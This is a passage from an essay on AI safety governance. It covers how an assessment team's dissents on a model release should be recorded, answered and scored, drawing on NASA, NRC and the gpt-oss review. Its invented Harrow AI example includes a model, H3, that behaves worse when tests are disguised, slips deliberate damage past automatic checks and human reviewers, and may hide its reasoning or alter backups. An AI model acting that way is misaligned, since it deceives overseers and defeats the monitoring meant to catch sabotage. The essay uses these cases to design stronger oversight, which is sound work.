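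Dissenters can also have their own interests. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force, which wanted a large missile force, dissented with a much higher number. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful. Because the Air Force had signed its dissent, readers could take its interests into account and, later, its mistake.

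#### Why consensus can mislead the sponsor

Suppose Harrow's five team members put the chance that the claim about H3 is wrong at 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 44%. The median is 4%, just below the 5% limit at which the committee would restrict the model, but the average is 12%, well above it. If the team has to agree on one figure, the outcome will depend on how it combines the estimates or on who argues most persistently, and the committee won't know that the team could have chosen a different figure.

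The committee needs to see the reason behind the 44%. Suppose the fifth member is the team's only expert on monitoring. She points out that the 20 errors Harrow's automatic checks caught were accidental and easy to spot, so they are weak evidence of whether the checks would catch deliberate damage. None of the others knows enough about monitoring to contradict her, and the committee should probably give her estimate more weight than theirs. If she were just more pessimistic about AI in general, the committee should give her estimate less weight.

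A minority statement also has drawbacks. It can sour relations within a small team, and members may write one instead of taking another day to resolve a disagreement that the records could settle. The developer may quote whichever part suits it. Members who want a reputation for independence may dissent over minor points. Most of these problems are manageable if a statement must address the verdict or the team's confidence in it, follow the same form as the team's other objections, and name a test that would settle the matter. A member who thinks the majority has exaggerated the risk should have the same right to write one.

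Harrow's mandate could include these clauses:

23. Findings. The team will quote each claim it disputes, say whether it disputes the conclusion, the support or both, and rate the severity for each. It will list what it didn't examine and what evidence would settle each objection.
24. Dates. The team will give its verdict on the evidence available when Harrow published its report and, separately, on all the evidence it has now.
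25. Estimates. Before anyone drafts the verdict, each member will privately record a final estimate of the chance that the claim is wrong. The team will publish all five estimates.
26. Minority statements. Any member may add up to two pages on the verdict or the team's confidence in it. The majority may reply but may not edit the statement. The author may ask the committee to withhold her name from the public.
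27. Placement. Every summary that gives the verdict, including Harrow's own, must mention any minority statement and its main reason. Harrow may redact a minority statement only on the grounds in clause 8.

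## Answering the dissent and keeping a record of who was right

A team's careful dissent may have no effect if nobody has to answer it. The US State Department has run a dissent channel since 1971. Its diplomats can send a message straight to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, who usually reply within 60 days. But *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of dissent procedures at six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that the reply need not address the merits of the dissent. Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, department staff have used the channel only five to ten times a year. One diplomat, Joseph Cassidy, used it to challenge American political strategy in Iraq and doesn't recall getting a formal reply. Much later he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

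Under the opposite rule, any dissent blocks a release. In the opening section's example, 45 of team B's 105 dissents are false alarms, and each would block a release needlessly, so the developer would press the team hard before it filed a dissent. If the team responded by dissenting only when it was nearly certain, its catch rate might fall to 30% and its false-alarm rate to 1%. Its likelihood ratio would then rise from 12 to 30, but it would miss 70 of the 100 wrong claims instead of 40. When it raised no objection, the chance that a claim was wrong would be 7.3% instead of 4.5%.

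An automatic block also lets the team use the threat of dissent as leverage. NASA's procedure usually puts a contested decision on hold. In a NASA seminar, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) listed cases where the threat of a formal dissent was enough to delay a programme's decisions.

### Four ways to answer

| Option | What it achieves | How it can fail |
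|---|---|---|
| Written reply to each point | The developer commits itself to reasons that others can check | The reply can be empty |
| Appeal to the board | Someone with power over the release hears the objection | The board may know only what managers tell it |
| Delay until answered | The developer has a reason to answer quickly | The team can prolong the delay by rejecting every answer |
| Decision by an outside authority | Someone with no stake in the release decides | It needs legal power and expert staff, and may be slow |

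The developer should answer every objection in writing, but only a critical one should delay the release. If the team rejects the answer to a critical objection, the board should decide, and the release should wait until it does. That way the team can't block a release indefinitely, and the developer gains nothing by putting off its answers.

Answering dissent works only if everyone knows who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the safety frameworks of twelve developers often leave unclear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Janssen proposes that a board explicitly choose whether to approve, approve with conditions, defer, redesign or reject, and write down what would make it reconsider. Managers could correct factual errors in the dissent but not soften its findings. Janssen has not tested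 the proposal, but it would at least show afterwards who had accepted which risk.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the shuttle during launch, and managers had declined to get pictures in orbit that could have shown how bad the damage was, according to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*. Michael Roberto, who studied the accident with Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer, concluded that NASA's culture and team dynamics had made it hard for technical experts to disagree or report bad news.

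The accident's investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with control over technical requirements and any exceptions to them. They wanted NASA headquarters to fund it directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually gave its engineering and safety staff their own funding and reporting lines, parallel to those of project managers. These staff also guide dissenters through the formal procedure.

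Under NASA (2023) policy, someone who disagrees with a decision can either support it fully anyway or raise a Formal Dissent, which works as follows:

1. The dissenter asks NASA to record the disagreement as a Formal Dissent and gives a clear rationale.
2. The two sides together write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present these together to the next level of management.
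4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the process or the outcome can appeal level by level, up to the head of NASA.
5. A manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

An AI developer could easily copy the joint statement of facts. Such a statement would have helped in the gpt-oss case below, where the two sides counted the recommendations differently. According to POGO, NASA also lets managers go ahead during a dispute if they accept responsibility for the risk. That is reasonable when they can still reverse the decision, but a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

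There is little evidence about how well NASA's dissent procedure works. At least two dissents have reached the head of the agency, and two cases that one safety manager helped with took four to seven months. When POGO wrote, NASA had no central record of dissents, though a June 2020 memo told each of its centres to keep its own list. Hyde and colleagues reported that the most common problem was disputes that festered because nobody had filed a dissent. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) reviewed whether the agency was meeting the Columbia investigators' intent. In that review, senior managers kept the structure and the independent funding, but decided to explain the route for dissent better and shorten it where they could.

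A right to dissent helps only if people are willing to use it. The procedure was also in force during the troubled 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner. NASA's investigators found that its commercial crew programme "prioritized provider success over technical rigor" and that years of being close to launch had damaged trust with the workforce, SpaceQ reported. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) saw many of the problems he had found in the Columbia case.

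### The nuclear regulator's differing opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its differing professional opinions programme in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. An employee or contractor can challenge any established position on a technical, legal or policy matter. A panel of at least three people investigates. Its members come from outside the chain of command where possible, and one comes from a list that the dissenter may supply. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. Employees can appeal to the agency's top career official and ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without their names.

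Staff rarely use the programme. NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions since 2004, of which one was withdrawn and 24 had led to a decision. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed slightly more than three opinions a year, but almost 15 objections a year through a separate process for objecting to drafts. POGO suggests that the second process gets more use because it is simpler and concerns proposals. AI developers should likewise invite dissent before they settle on a release, when changing course is easier.

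The programme has long been slow. In 2000 the NRC's inspector general found that some cases had stayed open for years. An NRC (2002) panel proposed a limit of 120 days and a right of appeal, but most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. Even so, 89% of the dissenters who answered a 2013 survey thought their panel's review was timely. An AI company that releases models every few months couldn't wait 200 days.

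These counts don't show how often the dissenters were right, or even how often the NRC agreed with them. Some opinions did have an effect. In 2019 the agency rejected an employee's dissent about reactor fuel, then clarified its policies and processes after he appealed.

The evidence on whether staff trust the programme is worrying but thin. In 2014 the agency reported that 15% of staff said they would be unwilling to use it. In a 2016 survey of people who had used it, every respondent reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings or lost career opportunities. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out that the survey was voluntary and that fewer than a dozen people file each year. The survey may therefore have had only a handful of respondents, and people with a grievance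 may have been more likely to reply. But in a 2015 survey of the whole agency, 20% of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. In 2017 Troy Pruett, a regional director who had filed an opinion himself, complained that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs".

The NRC revised the programme on 6 March 2026 to make it much faster. An agency official said it had been "pretty slow" and that many of the issues weren't very significant for safety, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Congress had told the agency to keep an objection's effect on decisions and schedules in proportion to its importance for safety. That is sensible, but the manager being challenged shouldn't judge that importance. In an AI assessment, the team's own severity rating should stand unless the board lowers it and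 gives its reasons.

The Department of Energy modelled its procedure partly on the NRC's and added a requirement that managers get a senior official's approval before departing from a panel's recommendations. An AI developer could require the full board's approval before managers override a critical objection.

### How OpenAI answered the gpt-oss reviewers

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, so anyone can download and retrain them. Before the release, OpenAI estimated what a malicious user could achieve by retraining the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which fell below the "High" level of capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

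OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review these methods, and gave them an early draft, details of the training data and a one-hour question session. According to the model card that OpenAI published with the models, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. For example, it added a laboratory troubleshooting test that the model could not have seen in training. It also listed the three highly urgent recommendations it had refused and gave a reason for each.

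| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| Allow the model several attempts and keep the best, across all tests | OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little further gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, from the risk thresholds, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly | The test gave a unique safety signal, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
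| Compare open and closed models in a way that allows for closed models' refusals | Closed models had almost never refused these harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little |

Someone with access to the closed models could check the last of these reasons. The reason for keeping ProtocolQA is persuasive, since dropping the test would have removed a safety check. But "little further gain" is a prediction about a test that OpenAI chose not to run in full, so it is less persuasive.

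In its own account, METR (2025) said it had made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those six and partly addressed the other. METR counted 8 of the 17 as implemented, including only 3 of the 11 less urgent ones, and noted that OpenAI counted 9. The totals also conflict. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made five, yet they would have to account for six of the 12 urgent ones. The two organisations may have merged or split some items differently, which a shared numbered list would have prevented.

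METR and OpenAI disagreed mainly about thresholds. METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model reaches High. OpenAI listed this recommendation as implemented, but METR said that OpenAI had not published clear criteria. OpenAI told METR that it decided through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. The person who raised an objection should therefore judge whether the answer is sufficient, and the record should show both views.

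OpenAI also influenced the record of this dispute. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR had used the comparison to describe how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. METR disclosed the removal and said that its conclusions had not changed.

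Written replies worked fairly well here partly because the questions were small. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned improving the tests and that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. So the case doesn't show how OpenAI would answer a reviewer who opposed releasing the model.

### What the rules require

A rule can require a developer to publish a safety plan or hire an assessor without requiring it to respond to the assessor's findings. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can show that they comply by signing the code of practice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Neither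 provision requires developers to publish or answer a dissent.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. It remains unclear what would count as a violation, but a developer that promised in its framework to answer every outside dissent within a month might risk a fine for breaking that promise. This gives developers a reason not to make one.

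A sponsor should not assume that Illinois SB 315, California's SB 813 and AB 1405, or New York's RAISE Act requires anyone to publish or answer a dissent unless a lawyer can point to the clause. The lawyer should check who receives the unredacted dissent, whether the developer must publish it, how soon the developer must answer and what happens if it doesn't. A rule that only licenses assessors, for example, would not require the developer to publish or answer their findings.

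The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, in which it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord is voluntary, so it can't legally oblige anyone to publish or answer a dissent. For now, a sponsor can most reliably create that duty by writing it into the mandate.

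### Keeping score

A developer that answers every dissent still doesn't learn whose judgement to trust next time. It can find out by keeping a log of each dissent and the later evidence. Janssen's register for a board's assumptions already includes an identifier, the exact statement, the grade of the evidence, a condition that would prove the statement false and a person responsible for the evidence. The log needs these fields plus each side's probability that the statement is wrong, a review date, the developer's answer and the outcome. The two sides should agree in advance on what would settle each dissent, and the arbitrator should record the outcome.

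In this invented example, Harrow AI's team disputed eight statements, and Harrow gave each a 10% chance of being wrong. The penalties are Brier scores, as in the section on testing, so lower is better.

| Harrow's statement | Team's probability that it is wrong | What happened by the review date | Team's penalty | Harrow's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks catch deliberate damage | 70% | Wrong: they missed 9 of 60 planted cases | 0.09 | 0.81 |
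| H3 can't complete the sabotage exercise | 40% | Right: H3 failed three more campaigns | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| H3 behaves the same when it recognises a test | 80% | Wrong: it behaved worse in disguised tests | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| January's monitoring records are complete | 30% | Right: an outside check found no gaps | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Human reviewers spot most damage | 60% | Wrong: they missed most planted faults | 0.16 | 0.81 |
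| H3 can't alter the backups | 75% | Harrow removed H3's access before anyone tested this | None yet | None yet |
| Staff see overnight alerts within an hour | 60% | Harrow hired night staff before anyone checked | None yet | None yet |
| H3 does no hidden reasoning | 50% | No new evidence, so the arbitrator set a later date | None yet | None yet |

On the five settled entries, the team's average penalty is about 0.11 and Harrow's is 0.49. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The team did well even though two of its five objections were wrong, because it had given those two its lowest probabilities.

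#### Dissents that led to a fix

Harrow fixed two of the problems before anyone knew whether they were real. If the arbitrator counted every fix as a win for the team, the team could improve its score by objecting to things that are easy to change. If the arbitrator dropped the fixed entries, a developer that acted quickly on good advice would erase the team's best work from the record.

Sometimes the arbitrator can still settle the question. Harrow could restore H3's old access in a sealed copy of the system and test whether H3 could alter the backups. Harrow's old logs may show how long staff took to respond to the alerts. When neither method works, the log should give a range. If both of Harrow's statements were wrong, the team's average over seven entries would be 0.11 and Harrow's 0.58. If both were right, the averages would be 0.21 and 0.35. The team scores better either way, so here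 the doubt about the two fixes doesn't change the ranking.

The log should also count the fixes separately. A team whose objections often lead to fixes is probably useful, even if nobody can prove that each problem was real.

#### What the scores leave out

Seven or eight entries are too few to rank anyone, so the developer should carry the log over from one assessment to the next. The log should also include the statements that the team accepted, because a log of dissents alone can't show what the team missed. If the team accepted 30 statements and gave each a 4% chance of being wrong, it should expect about one to be wrong. If four were wrong, the team was probably overconfident, because four or more errors would happen only about 3% of the time if its estimates were accurate and the errors independent.

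Scoring works poorly for the claims that matter most, those about rare catastrophes. If one reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% for each of ten models, another puts it at 5%, and none happens, the evidence favours the first reviewer by a factor of only about 1.5 (0.99¹⁰ ÷ 0.95¹⁰). The team should therefore log each reviewer's supporting steps, which later tests can settle. It should log the overall claim separately, because a reviewer can be right about a step and wrong about the conclusion. The US Energy Department, for example, correctly doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, but still judged that Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons programme.

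Harrow's mandate could end with these clauses:

28. Answers. Within 10 working days of receiving the report, Harrow will answer each objection by fixing the problem, disputing the objection or accepting the risk, and will give its reasons. The team will mark each answer as sufficient, partial or insufficient, and publish the answers and marks with its report.
29. Hold. Harrow will not widen H3's use while a critical objection is open. The objection closes when the team marks the answer sufficient or the committee rules on it.
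30. Ruling. Harrow and the team will give the committee a joint statement of the facts they agree on. The committee will hear both sides together and rule within 20 working days. If it overrules the team, the members who voted to do so will sign their reasons, and Harrow will publish them.
31. Appeal. The team may appeal to the full board within five working days. The hold will continue until the board rules.
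32. Log. Harrow and the team will each record a probability for every statement the team examined, with a review date and the evidence that would settle it. The arbitrator will record the outcomes, and Harrow will publish the scores every year.
33. Fixes. Before Harrow fixes a disputed problem, it will save a copy of the affected system and its records, unless the delay would be dangerous. If nobody can settle the question afterwards, the log will show the range of possible scores.
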